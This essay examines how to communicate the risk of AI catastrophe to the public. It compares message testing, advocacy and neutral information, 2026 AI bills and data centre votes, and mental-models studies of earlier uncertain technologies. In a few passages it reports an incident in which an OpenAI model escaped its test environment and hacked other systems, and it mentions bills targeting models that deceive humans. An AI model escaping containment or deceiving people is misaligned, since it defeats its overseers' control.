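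The test also doesn't show why existential risk did badly. People would choose the message as least compelling whether they found extinction too frightening to think about, found it dull or thought it wouldn't happen. Fear of death is a weak explanation, since weapons of mass destruction did better and the focus groups kept returning to two teenagers' suicides when they discussed children. If the main problem is disbelief, a campaign may need a better argument more than a different subject.

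Later work suggests that the order of topics matters. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that one account appealed to both liberal and conservative men and women in focus groups from July and August 2026. The account began with present problems such as jobs and harm to children, then described an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked others, and only then turned to future catastrophe.

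Seismic did not report testing whether its messages left people better informed. That may not matter for a campaign, but it means a mental-models team could not use the ranking to choose its content. Once the team had decided what readers needed to know, the ranking could still help with a title or an opening sentence.

### Manipulation and false neutrality

People who think risk communication should inform decisions accuse those who use it to raise concern of manipulation. The National Research Council committee noted that persuasion disguised as information works best when nobody notices it and can badly damage the source's credibility if somebody does. In 1976, during a California referendum on nuclear power, the San Francisco office of a federal energy agency distributed 78,000 pamphlets defending the technology's safety. The pamphlets drew a critical report from government auditors,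 angered Congress and damaged the agency's credibility.

Seismic's strategy carries a similar risk. A parent who joins a campaign to protect children from chatbots may feel used if they learn that its organisers were mainly worried about extinction. The campaigners can answer that independent audits would serve both purposes, and that Trippenbach and colleagues want each everyday harm presented as evidence that wider rules are needed. This is a good answer if the campaign is open about its wider aim from the start. The Seismic ranking does not show whether a message about children would still appeal to people once they knew that aim.

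Campaigners accuse informers of false neutrality. Every message leaves something out, and no wording is neutral, because even equivalent descriptions of the same fact affect people differently. The committee itself cites an experiment on an imaginary vaccine that cuts the chance of a disease from 20% to 10%. People liked the vaccine less when it was described as working in half of all cases than when it was described as giving full protection against one of two equally common strains. Careful research also takes months, during which companies lobby and legislators vote, so waiting for a perfectly balanced leaflet can help whichever side is already ahead.

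The point about wording is correct, but messages still differ in how far they go beyond informing. The National Research Council committee ordered techniques from emphasis and framing, which are close to pure information, through one-sided evidence and appeals to authority and emotion, to deception. A communicator who wants to inform can stay near the information end by keeping to facts that are relevant to the decision. The committee also recommends showing drafts to partisans where possible, because groups with opposing values are certain to complain about a slant. For a message about AI, the partisans would be readers who fear catastrophe and readers who think the fear is a distraction.

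Delay is harder to answer, because a full mental-models study will miss a vote that is a month away. The committee accepted that informing people is sometimes not enough, and it rejected a rule that officials should never advocate in public debate. After evidence emerged that certain chemicals were damaging the ozone layer, some US officials pushed their own government towards a treaty to cut production, and the committee thought persuasion could be appropriate in such a case. However, it wanted stronger forms of influence to have democratic backing, as cigarette warnings did once Congress had debated and enacted them. An agency that wanted to alarm the public about AI would need a similar mandate, though a private campaign would not.

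Open advocacy can even help people understand an issue. The committee observed that judges and interested citizens often learn by comparing messages from sources they know are trying to influence them. So a group does nothing wrong by arguing for limits on AI in its own name. But it would mislead readers if it chose facts for their effect and then presented its message as the product of a mental-models study, because readers would think an expert model had determined the content.

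### Whose interests extinction warnings serve

Some critics object to the warnings themselves, whichever goal the communicator has. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) reviews 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and finds many bold claims with little support. Bareis and colleagues worry that talk of extinction draws money and regulators' attention away from the power of large technology companies and from the use of AI to police vulnerable groups. They quote another scholar's phrase for such fears, "wishful worries", meaning problems we would rather have than the present ones. Some critics they cite go further and see the warnings as a political manoeuvre by people who want to accelerate technology or who give great weight to the distant future.

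Bareis and colleagues cite two examples of the warnings' influence. The president of the European Commission repeated the 2023 extinction warning in a speech to the European Parliament, and the Center for AI Safety helped to draft SB 1047, a Californian bill on catastrophic harms that the state's governor vetoed. Trippenbach and colleagues looked at the same years and found that the warnings had mobilised nobody. Both accounts could be right, since politicians can repeat a warning without changing what voters search for. If so, the critics' complaint applies more to officials and experts than to the public. University of Zurich researchers found that respondents clearly distinguish abstract scenarios from tangible problems and take the tangible ones particularly seriously, which is some evidence that the public has not lost sight of present harms.

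A company head who warns of extinction may be acting out of self-interest, since the warning may bring attention or rules that burden smaller rivals, but it could still be true. The finding about weak support is more useful to a mental-models team, because an expert model drawn from those papers would have the same weaknesses. But Bareis and colleagues searched only for papers in two academic databases, while acknowledging that blogs, books and commentaries dominate this debate, so they may have missed some of the better arguments along with many worse ones.

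### One fact in two messages

The 2023 warning itself shows how the two goals affect a text. The Center for AI Safety collected signatures from AI experts and public figures for a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A campaigner might write:

> The people who build AI warn that it could wipe us out. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the head of OpenAI have put the danger alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Ask your representative to require safety tests before the next system comes out.

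Someone trying to inform a decision about the same safety tests might write:

In 2023 many AI researchers and some company heads signed a statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The statement does not give a probability or explain how extinction would happen. Other researchers think the fear is unfounded and want governments to deal with the harm AI does now. Someone judging a proposal for safety tests would need to know what the tests could detect and what they would delay.

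The campaigner's draft leaves out the researchers who disagree, and its phrase "the people who build AI" implies that all of them share a view that only some hold. The National Research Council committee treats this kind of omission as the difference between using authority to persuade and using it to inform. People who lack the time to study an issue often adopt the position of someone they trust, so it helps them to know who thinks what, but they also need to know whether similar experts think the opposite.

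The comparison with nuclear war is risky. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* suggests that such comparisons might provoke a backlash, either because people care strongly about the other threat or because they don't find the comparison credible, although its data don't clearly show that this happens. But the comparison can make the scale clear to a reader who might otherwise think the warning is about job losses. The request at the end may be the draft's best feature. Big Think's *Study Finds That Fear Won’t Don’t Do It* describes Berkeley research suggesting that climate communicators should spend less time on the threat and more on clear, realistic solutions.

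The informer's draft has omissions too. It drops the familiar names and the comparison, and with them most of the urgency, so fewer people may finish it. It mentions two camps without giving the size of either, so readers could think experts are evenly divided. It also omits the signatories' commercial interests. Including them would help readers decide whom to trust, but it would also hint at a motive the writer can't prove. Finally, the last sentence is of little use to readers who have no proposal for safety tests to judge.

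## Which decisions about AI catastrophe ordinary citizens face

A householder who finds radon in the basement can pay a contractor to get rid of it, which makes the family safer whatever the neighbours do. Almost nobody can lower the risk of AI catastrophe that way. No test kit measures a household's exposure, and a disaster caused by AI would harm careful people along with careless ones.

A message about AI catastrophe therefore needs to inform some other decision, and researchers have to choose that decision early. *Risk Communication*'s chapter *Creating an Expert Model of the Risk* advises that the set of decisions should guide the expert model, because much of what specialists know is irrelevant to the choices readers face. Without a list of decisions, an expert model of AI catastrophe could grow to include every training technique. Most of the choices open to ordinary people involve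 pressuring governments or companies.

### Voting and lobbying

Elections probably give most people their best chance to influence AI policy, since a law can bind every developer in a country. After the US midterms of November 2026, Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judged that AI had not decided people's votes outside some local races and ballot measures, but that the Democrats' sweeping win made a strong AI law much more likely. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports an NBC exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. This seems to contradict Hashim's judgement about votes, but both could be true, because a lifelong Democrat can sincerely call AI a major factor and still vote as before. The poll also combined AI with data centres, so it can't show how many voters were thinking of catastrophe and how many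 of electricity bills.

A voter worried about catastrophe needs to know which measures a candidate supports, because the proposals differ widely. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the most drastic, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, in September 2026. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the bill would also ban systems with "precursor" abilities, such as deceiving humans or helping to design weapons of mass destruction. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported penalties of up to 20 years in prison and judged the bill unlikely to pass in the Congress sitting at the time.

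*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three less sweeping proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Who would check the models | Main limits on developers |
|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence | Permanent ban on superintelligence; pause on other advanced AI until safety rules exist |
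| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding safety standards; the government could limit how fast capabilities grow |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Approval needed before each release of an advanced model |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | Dangerous models could be blocked, but no binding federal safety standards |

Other proposals concern what happens when something goes wrong. *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026) describes the original FRONTIER Act, which would have made developers report serious safety incidents and undergo independent audits. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) covers a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models.

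Details in these bills could change a voter's mind. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence to include systems that "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. One could argue that this already covers systems on sale today, which might surprise a voter who expects the ban to apply only to far more powerful future machines. A voter who prefers the SAFE AI Act because it is strict might reconsider on learning that most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem. Being worried about AI doesn't settle which bill to support either. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously, but Roll Call reports that he wanted "a more measured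 approach".

People can also write to their representatives, which takes little effort, though the effect depends on who receives the letter. Hashim calculated that if the Democrats held 56 Senate seats, they would need only four Republicans to pass a bill. A letter to an undecided Republican would therefore probably have more effect than one to a senator who has already decided. To write a useful letter, a constituent needs to know the senator's position and which bill is still under consideration.

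### Data centres and protest

In the same elections, dozens of places voted on data centres, the buildings full of computers where companies train and run AI systems. Gage counts 41 local measures across ten states, 40 of which went against the industry. In *Voters reject data centers in local ballot initiatives*, Teale (2026) likewise reports one success for data centres in more than 40 votes. In *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, Betz (2026) cites voters' concerns about energy bills, land use and local control.

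None of these concerns is about catastrophe. A resident who opposes a data centre to prevent catastrophe is assuming that the company won't build elsewhere and so will have less computing power, that AI will therefore advance more slowly, and that people will use the extra time to make it safer. The first assumption is probably wrong when only one town refuses, because the company can try the next county. Many refusals together might have more effect. Hashim quotes a Goldman Sachs warning that short-term moratoria could affect about 45% of the planned expansion in US capacity. Even then, companies could build abroad, and Elon Musk responded to the results by saying that data centres in space looked appealing.

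Local opposition can also change what politicians promise. Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, describes how Texas Democrats at every level of the ballot added the issue to their platforms. James Talarico, who won a Senate seat, wanted to end a state tax break for data centres projected to cost $3.3 billion. Gina Hinojosa, who won the governorship, had called for a moratorium until the legislature could meet. The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers* describes a bill that explicitly links data centres to AI law. It would halt construction nationwide until Congress passed comprehensive AI legislation.

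Protesters need to know what the people they are protesting against can grant. A county board may be able to refuse a building permit, but it can't order a safety test in a distant laboratory. A neighbour who objects to the noise from a site can vote against it without having an opinion on superintelligence.

### Money, work, products and supplies

Small donors have little influence on elections. By Gage's figures, super PACs focused on AI (political committees that can spend unlimited sums) had spent $72.3 million by 6 November. Groups that favour the industry spent $27.9 million of this, and groups that favour safety rules or oppose the industry on populist grounds spent $44.4 million. A $50 gift would be less than a millionth of the total. The same gift might do more at a small research group, but the donor would need to know what the group would do with more money, which is hard to find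 out. Track records can also mislead donors. All 11 candidates whom two of the populist groups opposed lost their races, but the groups may have picked candidates who were already behind.

For a few people, the choice of work probably matters more than any vote. Cappelletti names employees of AI companies who endorsed the Sanders–Casar bill, including Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who thinks existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome of the present course. People with such skills could do safety research, join a regulator, refuse to build the systems or argue from inside a company. To choose, they would need to know what they are good at, who would do the job if they didn't, and whether their safety work would also make AI more powerful. Students face a version of this decision when they choose a course, but a nurse who wants to stay in nursing doesn't need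 to consider it.

Customers can stop using a product or switch to a competitor. One cancelled subscription has little effect on a large company, and switching helps only if the competitor is more careful, so customers would need a fair comparison of the companies' safety practices. An organised boycott could have more effect, and some people may be willing to join one. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 74% of Americans said they did not trust the leaders of AI companies, though such general distrust doesn't help customers decide which company to leave.

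How people use AI also affects the gradual loss of human influence. A manager who lets an AI system approve payments without a human check contributes a little to that loss. The manager needs to know how often the system makes mistakes and whether the staff could take over the work again.

Personal preparation is the closest equivalent to fixing a basement, because it protects the person who does it. Stored water, medicines and masks could help in a pandemic started with AI or a long power cut after a cyberattack, and would also help in an ordinary storm. They would not help in a catastrophe that killed everyone, and they don't make one less likely. Ordinary emergency advice covers most of what a household needs to know.

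### When the probability changes the choice

It is tempting to treat the probability of catastrophe as the main fact that people need. Whether it is decision-relevant depends on the choice. Suppose that a measure costs C, that a catastrophe would cause a loss L, and that the measure would avert a share r of the risk. If the probability of catastrophe without the measure is p, then the expected benefit is p × r × L. The measure is worth taking if this exceeds C, or in other words if

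p > C / (L × r)

The right-hand side is the threshold. Here are two measures with invented numbers, taking the loss from a catastrophe as 100:

| Measure | Cost | Share of risk averted | Threshold | Net benefit if p = 1% | Net benefit if p = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause on advanced AI | 2 | 40% | 2 / (100 × 0.40) = 5% | −1.6 | +6 |
| Incident-reporting rule | 0.02 | 5% | 0.02 / (100 × 0.05) = 0.4% | +0.03 | +0.98 |

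Suppose also that expert estimates run from 1% to 20%. Someone who believes the lowest estimate should oppose the pause, and someone who believes the highest should support it, but both should support the reporting rule. A message about the pause therefore needs to include the experts' disagreement, while one about the reporting rule could leave it out. Merz used similar reasoning to pick the few side effects that mattered to surgical patients.

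The decision also depends on the other numbers, which people may have thought about less. If other countries carried on, so that the pause averted only 5% of the risk, its threshold would rise to 40%, and even the most worried of these experts should oppose it. If the pause still averted 40% of the risk but its cost were only 0.2, the threshold would fall to 0.5%, and all of them should support it. The reporting rule is also open to doubt. If the probability of catastrophe is 1%, the rule has to avert at least 2% of the risk to be worthwhile, and a reader who expects companies to hide their incidents could reasonably think it wouldn't. For many readers, an explanation of how a measure would work may therefore be more useful than another estimate of the probability of catastrophe.

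The size of the loss in the formula depends partly on values. Someone who counts all the future generations that extinction would prevent might put it at 10,000, which would lower the threshold for the pause to 0.05%. If the loss is large enough, the formula favours almost any precaution that has some effect, and many people take this as a reason to distrust it in extreme cases. A pause could also increase the risk by letting less careful developers catch up, in which case no probability would justify it on these grounds. A research team can therefore use the threshold to find out which facts matter, but shouldn't present the result as a final decision.

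### Support that does not depend on fear

Engagious found real opinions that resemble the case of the reporting rule. Its 2026 focus groups were dial tests, in which people typically turn a dial to show their reaction as they listen to a script. The script proposed six policies:

- federal testing of AI systems for risks
- a duty on AI companies to report worrying incidents
- a "kill switch" for turning off AI in a crisis
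- stronger export controls on AI chips
- freedom for states to pass safety laws if Congress does nothing
- more say for citizens over data centres

In the July round, participants supported these policies whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe.

That position is reasonable if the policies also do some good now. If B is a measure's benefit apart from any effect on catastrophe, the threshold becomes (C − B) / (L × r). If the reporting rule costs 0.02 and prevents 0.03 of ordinary harm, such as leaks of private data, it is worth having even when the probability of catastrophe is zero.

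The evidence is fairly weak, because Engagious gives no participant numbers or percentages, and the participants heard a script that argued for the policies. However, the Quinnipiac poll that Newsweek cites shows a similar pattern. In it, 91% of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI, while somewhat more than half expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. Many people therefore want guardrails without expecting AI to do them more harm than good.

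A message about these six policies therefore need not begin by persuading readers that catastrophe is likely. It would be more useful to explain who would do the testing, what would happen to a model that failed and how much the rules would cost. Participants raised such questions themselves. Conservatives accepted specific measures more readily than "more regulation" in general. Some liberals expected companies to ignore the rules or the government to enforce them badly, and one woman asked who would regulate the regulators. Some conservative men feared that US rules would leave China unrestricted, though most of them supported a binding international agreement.

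The probability can still matter when people choose between a weak law and a strong one. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that a licensing system costs 0.5 more than a reporting rule and removes another 10% of the risk. Licensing is worth the extra cost only if the probability of catastrophe is above 0.5 / (100 × 0.10), or 5%. Almost everyone in the Quinnipiac poll wanted guardrails, but that doesn't show whether they would choose the SAFE AI Act or the FRONTIER Act.

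A message about a ban or a pause has to address whether catastrophe is plausible. The July script relied on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found these fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August Engagious replaced the warnings with the story of the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped. Most participants had not heard of it, many were horrified, and future dangers no longer seemed implausible to them. This suggests that extinction did so badly in the message test by Trippenbach and colleagues partly because people didn't believe it could happen. But the August script also differed in other ways, including an open admission that the danger sounded like Hollywood, so the incident may not explain the whole change. A writer who wants to inform readers should also explain that the incident shows what one model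 did, not how likely a catastrophe is.

### Whether one person's understanding matters

A citizen could understand AI policy well and still have no effect on it. One vote almost never decides an election, so a voter gets almost no personal benefit from hours spent studying AI bills. Economists call ignorance rational in such cases. A radon leaflet is worth reading because readers can reduce their own risk, but on this view a leaflet about AI policy is mostly a waste of their time.

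The objection is strong for voters who care only about themselves. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the better of two candidates would make each of 300 million people $100 better off, and that one vote has a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding the election. The vote is worth a thousandth of a cent to the voter but $3,000 to the country. A voter who picks at random is as likely to do harm as good, so their expected contribution is zero. If some reading raises the chance of picking the better candidate from 50% to 60%, the contribution becomes 0.6 × $3,000 − 0.4 × $3,000, or $600, which makes an evening of reading worthwhile for anyone who cares about other people. But the chance of deciding the result falls steeply when a race is one-sided, and the $100 is an assumption about how much better one policy is than the other, which people disagree about.

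According to Condorcet's jury theorem, if voters judge independently and each is slightly more likely than not to be right, the majority of a large electorate is very likely to be right. With 10,001 voters who are each right 51% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If each is right only 49% of the time, the majority is wrong about 98% of the time. A small improvement in average understanding can therefore matter a great deal, even though no single voter would notice it. Real voters don't judge independently, because they watch the same news and pick up the same mistakes. These shared errors don't cancel out in a large vote the way random errors tend to, so a mental-models team has reason to look for misconceptions that many people hold.

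Other democratic arguments don't depend on who wins. People who have to live with a risk are entitled to understand the decisions others make about it and to question the officials responsible. Kara Morgan and Fischhoff, in Issues in Science and Technology, similarly defend the mental-models approach because it respects the public's right to understand the science relevant to their decisions. That right gives governments and researchers a reason to publish clear information, but it doesn't oblige busy people to read it, so the information should be short.

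## Drawing an expert model for technologies still poorly understood

Once a mental-models team has chosen the decision it wants to inform, it has to draw the expert model. For radon, measurements supported most of the arrows in the model. The nearest precedents for AI catastrophe are studies of technologies whose harms nobody had measured and, in some cases, nobody had seen. These studies covered power lines, nanoparticles, animal-to-human transplants, carbon storage and solar geoengineering, though none matches AI catastrophe closely.

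### Power lines and the missing mechanism

Instruments can measure the electric and magnetic fields that power lines and electrical appliances produce, but in the 1980s scientists did not know whether these fields made people ill. According to *Possible health hazards from exposure to power-frequency electric and magnetic fields* (2000), the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers concluded in 1989 that there was too little data to say whether ordinary exposure was a hazard. An influence diagram would show a solid arrow from a power line to the field in a nearby bedroom, and an arrow with a question mark from that field to disease.

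Granger Morgan's group at Carnegie Mellon spent years studying whether power-frequency electric and magnetic fields might be a health hazard and how people perceive that risk. Carnegie Mellon supplied the review of the health evidence for the Office of Technology Assessment's *Biological Effects of Power Frequency Electric & Magnetic Fields* (1989), a background report for the US Congress. *Power-Line Frequency Electric and Magnetic Fields* (1985), an earlier pilot study by Morgan, Slovic and colleagues, tested how people react to information about a hazard that might not exist. In it, 116 Carnegie Mellon alumni rated 16 hazards, read about the fields, and then rated power lines and electric blankets again. Before the reading, participants thought both were among the least risky items, and 48% put electric blankets at the very bottom.

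Reading about the fields made people more worried. On seven-point scales, their dread of power-line fields rose by an average of 1.2 points. Their ratings of how well scientists understood the risk fell by 1.4 points, which is arguably a success, since scientists did not understand it. But they also became 0.7 points surer that the fields were a risk at all, although the researchers saw no definitive evidence of significant harm. Readers still wanted only modest regulation.

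Some participants read a version that did not mention cancer or birth defects. Others read one without the explanation of what fields are or the comparison with everyday sources. Neither omission clearly changed the effect. But each version had only about 40 readers, and the groups already differed before reading, so the study could easily have missed a difference. Morgan and colleagues warned against concluding that the details don't matter.

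The details did seem to matter in a later test of a 16-page brochure that the Carnegie Mellon group wrote with funding from the Electric Power Research Institute. The brochure was a short version of a booklet with more than 100,000 copies in circulation, and it discussed the scientific uncertainty at length. MacGregor, Slovic and Morgan (1994), in *Perception of Risks From Electromagnetic Fields*, questioned readers before and after they read it, and found that specific parts of the content strongly influenced their beliefs about harm. The sample was 60 Oregon residents in 1990 and another 139 in a 1993 replication, according to the study's EMF-Portal entry.

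MacGregor (1994), in *Risk Perception, Communication, and Community Relations*, adds that readers became alert to illnesses such as chronic depression even though the text they read stated explicitly that there was no evidence of a link. MacGregor's explanation, which is useful to anyone drawing a diagram with a gap in it, is that scientists did not know how the fields could cause illness, so readers supplied their own mechanism. They reasoned that the fields interfere with the body's natural electricity, much as a light dimmer might interfere with a radio. This idea could explain cancer, heart attacks and mental illness equally well, so it made almost any illness seem a plausible effect of the fields. A before-and-after test can't rule out that the lengthy questioning contributed to people's increased worry, but that wouldn't explain why so many of them thought of interference.

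Communicators need to be honest about what experts don't know, but readers may still supply their own explanation. Someone who learns that experts can't say exactly how an AI system would escape human control might borrow a mechanism from films, such as a machine that wakes up and resents its makers. A team can check for this by asking test readers to explain in their own words how the harm would come about.

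People can sometimes make a decision even when an arrow in the expert model is unknown. Bostrom and Morgan surveyed people about 40 options for reducing exposure to the fields. Someone who can easily move a bed away from a strong source may do so before biologists establish whether the fields cause harm, because people can find out whether an option reduces their exposure. The equivalent of exposure for AI catastrophe is much less clear.

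### Nanoparticles and arrows based on judgement

Engineered nanoparticles are manufactured particles so small that they may behave differently in the body from larger pieces of the same material. By 2005, toxicologists had published some early studies of their health effects, but a full understanding seemed years or even decades away. Kara Morgan did not wait for it. For *Development of a Preliminary Framework for Informing the Risk Analysis* (2005), she interviewed nanotechnology researchers and organized what they knew by the usual stages of a risk assessment, from a particle's properties, to people's contact with it, to its effects inside the body.

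Morgan could have used data on better-known particles, such as ultrafine dust in polluted air or debris from medical devices. But engineered particles might have such unusual properties that using these data would add uncertainty instead of removing it. Researchers who extrapolate from today's AI systems to much more capable ones take the same risk.

The framework was meant to indicate which properties might make a particle more dangerous, so that researchers could decide what to study first. If an arrow was wrong, a laboratory might waste some time. A mental-models team uses its diagram to decide which lay beliefs are mistaken and what to tell thousands of readers, so its arrows may need to be more reliable than those used to set research priorities.

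Expert judgement is still evidence. A toxicologist who has studied fine dust for years has reasons to suspect one kind of particle more than another. But an arrow in the model looks the same whether it is based on fifty experiments or a few interviews. A team could use solid lines for measured effects and dashed lines for judgement, and explain the dashes in the caption.

Morgan also designed the framework to take in new results as laboratories produced them. The power-line group also updated its material with a three-part series of booklets in 1995, which the National Academies' *Review of Completed Projects* listed among those that came highly recommended. Updating is sensible, but it only helps if evidence arrives on the doubtful arrow. Laboratories can gradually find out whether a particle damages lung cells. Experiments can show how present AI systems behave, but nobody will have direct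 evidence about the last arrow, the one that ends in catastrophe, until it is too late to use it. Each update also requires a mental-models team to compare its old interviews with the new version of the diagram.

A later study of nanomaterials shows how an expert model can become circular. Malsch, Subramanian and colleagues (2017), in *Comparing mental models of prospective users*, used the design of a software tool as their expert model. The tool helps companies and regulators weigh the risks and benefits of products containing nanomaterials, and its design drew on what those groups said they needed. Malsch and colleagues acknowledged that the model was therefore not independent.

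Their comparison could still reveal differences in priorities. In an early round of interviews, four regulators gave risk assessment an average priority of 8.6 out of 10 and economic indicators 4.1, while 13 people from industry rated the two about equally. But the comparison could not show that anyone was wrong about nanomaterials. A team that built its AI diagram from a company's safety checklist and then interviewed the company's staff would have the same problem.

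### A diagram against stories

Surgeons hope to relieve the shortage of human organs by transplanting organs from genetically modified pigs. One risk is that a pig virus could combine with a human virus inside a patient and start an epidemic of an unfamiliar disease. *Communicating about xenotransplantation* (Bruine de Bruin, Guevenç and Fischhoff, 2009) examined how to explain this risk when no such epidemic had happened. It is therefore the closest of these cases to a catastrophe that exists only in forecasts.

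Fischhoff showed two versions of the diagram in a 2013 talk, *Risk analysis*. The simple version has three questions: whether the pig has a virus, whether the patient is infected, and whether the infection can spread. An outbreak is possible only if all three answers are yes. The detailed version has 18 variables, including how far doctors suppress the patient's immune system, how compatible the two viruses are, and how infectious the combined virus would be. Specialists can discuss each variable separately even if none of them could quantify the overall risk.

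The researchers randomly assigned people to receive the same information as a diagram, as scenarios based on the diagram, or as both. Participants found the formats equally clear and studied them for equally long. Those who saw only the diagram identified causes and effects better than those who read only the scenarios, and they considered transplants less risky. Results for people who received both were generally in between.

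The diagram may have made the risk seem smaller because it showed that an outbreak requires three conditions, whose probabilities multiply. Suppose (the figures are invented) that each of the three questions has a one in ten chance of a yes, given that the earlier answers were yes. The chance of an outbreak is then 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10, or 1 in 1,000. The diagram presents each condition separately. In a story that ends with an outbreak, all three have already been met, and a reader can easily forget how unlikely that was. If this explanation is right, the scenarios anchored people on one course of events.

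But the neat boxes and arrows may also have given the impression that experts had the matter under control, and the experiment can't separate these explanations. Nobody knew the true risk, so nobody can say whether the diagram readers or the scenario readers were closer to it. The diagram readers' better score on causes and effects is also less impressive than it sounds, because causes and effects are what a diagram shows.

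Both worries would be fairly easy to test for AI. To find out whether a diagram lends false authority, researchers could show two groups the same diagram, with the judgement-based arrows dashed for only one group, and ask participants how sure they think experts are about each arrow. To test for anchoring, they could give some readers one story and others several different ones, and ask everyone how else the harm might come about. If people who had just read about an AI-designed virus could think only of viruses, the single story would have anchored them.

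Scenarios may still be worth using, because a busy person who finds an 18-box diagram in a leaflet may skip it, whereas volunteers in an experiment study whatever researchers give them.

### Carbon storage and its alternatives

Mayer and Bruine de Bruin (2014) adapt the method to public decisions about emerging technologies in *The 'Mental Models' Methodology for Developing Communications*. One such technology is carbon capture and storage (CCS), which traps a power station's carbon dioxide and stores it instead of releasing it into the air. Bruine de Bruin, Mayer and Morgan (2015) explain what they learned from applying the method to CCS in *Developing communications about CCS*.

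A team studying carbon storage found that an expert model of that technology alone was too narrow. Most people knew little about carbon storage, thought of its risks first and associated it with nuclear waste. They wanted to know how it compared with wind and solar power. The team therefore wrote fact sheets describing the same attributes of ten low-carbon technologies and built a computer tool that let people put together a realistic mix. Pennsylvania residents who used these materials understood the subject better and reluctantly accepted carbon storage as part of the mix.

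That acceptance depends partly on how the team set the task. People had to choose a mix of technologies that would cut emissions, so they had to accept some of them. A sceptic of carbon storage could fairly object that the task left no room to question whether emissions should be cut. A message about AI could similarly compare a pause with licensing and incident reporting, but it should include the option of no new rules, or it will presuppose that governments must act.

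The team also tested its wording by having members of the public read drafts aloud and suggest improvements. One reader suggested the phrase "because sometimes the wind is not blowing" to explain why wind power has limits. Readers also asked how long each technology would last, which the experts had left out because they had already allowed for it in the costs. Asking this required no expertise in carbon storage, so lay readers can improve an expert model even when they know little about the technology, if they can see what a decision-maker would want to ask.

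Bruine de Bruin, Mayer and Morgan also advise communicating before people have formed an opinion. In one of the team's experiments, people saw a one-sided appeal for or against carbon storage, with few or no facts, and then read the balanced material. Those who had seen the positive appeal interpreted the material more favourably than those who had seen the negative one.

Communicating early about a poorly understood technology is risky because the expert model is least reliable at the start. A team may later have to retract something, but if it waits for better science, campaigners and companies will have made the first impression. Researchers have argued that silence also makes people suspect that someone is hiding the facts. With AI, it is partly too late to communicate early because many people already have firm opinions, so anyone testing a message should first ask readers what they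 have heard.

### A map for each scholar

Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight away, most likely with small particles high in the atmosphere. Scholars disagree about whether anyone should even research it. In *Eliciting Mental Models for Understanding Reasoning for and Against Solar Geoengineering Research*, Rothman, Aminpour and colleagues (2023) produced a separate map for each of ten scholars, rather than averaging their views into one expert model or drawing one model for each camp.

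The researchers first analysed 59 publications and extracted 22 concepts and 61 links between them. They gave each link a direction but left its sign and strength open. The scholars filled these in by answering questions such as whether more laboratory research would increase or decrease efforts to cut emissions, and by how much. They could also add causes of their own. The result is a fuzzy cognitive map, in which every link has a positive or negative strength, so that a computer can estimate how a change in one concept affects the rest.

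In an example with invented numbers, two scholars accept the same four links in such a map and disagree about only one. Opponents of research often argue that it would weaken efforts to cut emissions, while some supporters reply that it could make people take climate change more seriously.

| Link | Opponent | Supporter |
|---|---|---|
| Research → understanding | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Understanding → harm to society | −0.6 | −0.6 |
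| Research → emissions cuts | −0.5 | +0.1 |
| Emissions cuts → harm to society | −0.8 | −0.8 |

To find the effect of research, multiply the strengths along each route and add the results. The opponent gets (0.5 × −0.6) + (−0.5 × −0.8), or +0.10, so research increases harm. The supporter gets (0.5 × −0.6) + (0.1 × −0.8), or −0.38, so research reduces it. Their opposite conclusions come entirely from the third link, which evidence about public reactions could help to settle. (The software for real maps uses a more complicated calculation.)

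Seven of the ten scholars supported laboratory research, but only four supported small outdoor experiments. In every case the scholar's map led to the same conclusion as their stated opinion. But the researchers had interviewed the scholars about inconsistencies and invited them to change their maps, which must have produced some of the agreement. The agreement is therefore not good evidence that the maps captured the scholars' reasoning. *Eliciting mental models of science and risk for disaster communication*, a review of 44 articles, lists researcher influence among the challenges of such work.

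The maps also can't represent objections that don't depend on consequences. Rothman and colleagues assumed that anyone who opposes research expects it to do society more harm than good. Someone who thinks people have no right to alter the planet's sunlight can't express that by making an arrow stronger or weaker.

Even so, separate maps seem the most promising of these techniques for a subject with rival camps, because they preserve agreements that cut across the camps. Most scholars on both sides thought that deploying the technology without research would increase the overall risk, and only one expected it to fall. A few opponents of outdoor experiments thought them necessary for understanding the technology, but wanted conditions such as international governance met first. An average of the ten maps would have hidden these agreements. However, ten people are too few to represent the field,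 and Rothman and colleagues describe their paper as a work in progress. A mental-models team would also have to decide how to compare a lay person's beliefs with ten different maps.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

As with these hazards, there is little or no record of the worst harm AI could cause. Some of the funding for information about AI risk also comes from organisations with a stake in the conclusions, as it did for the power-line brochure.

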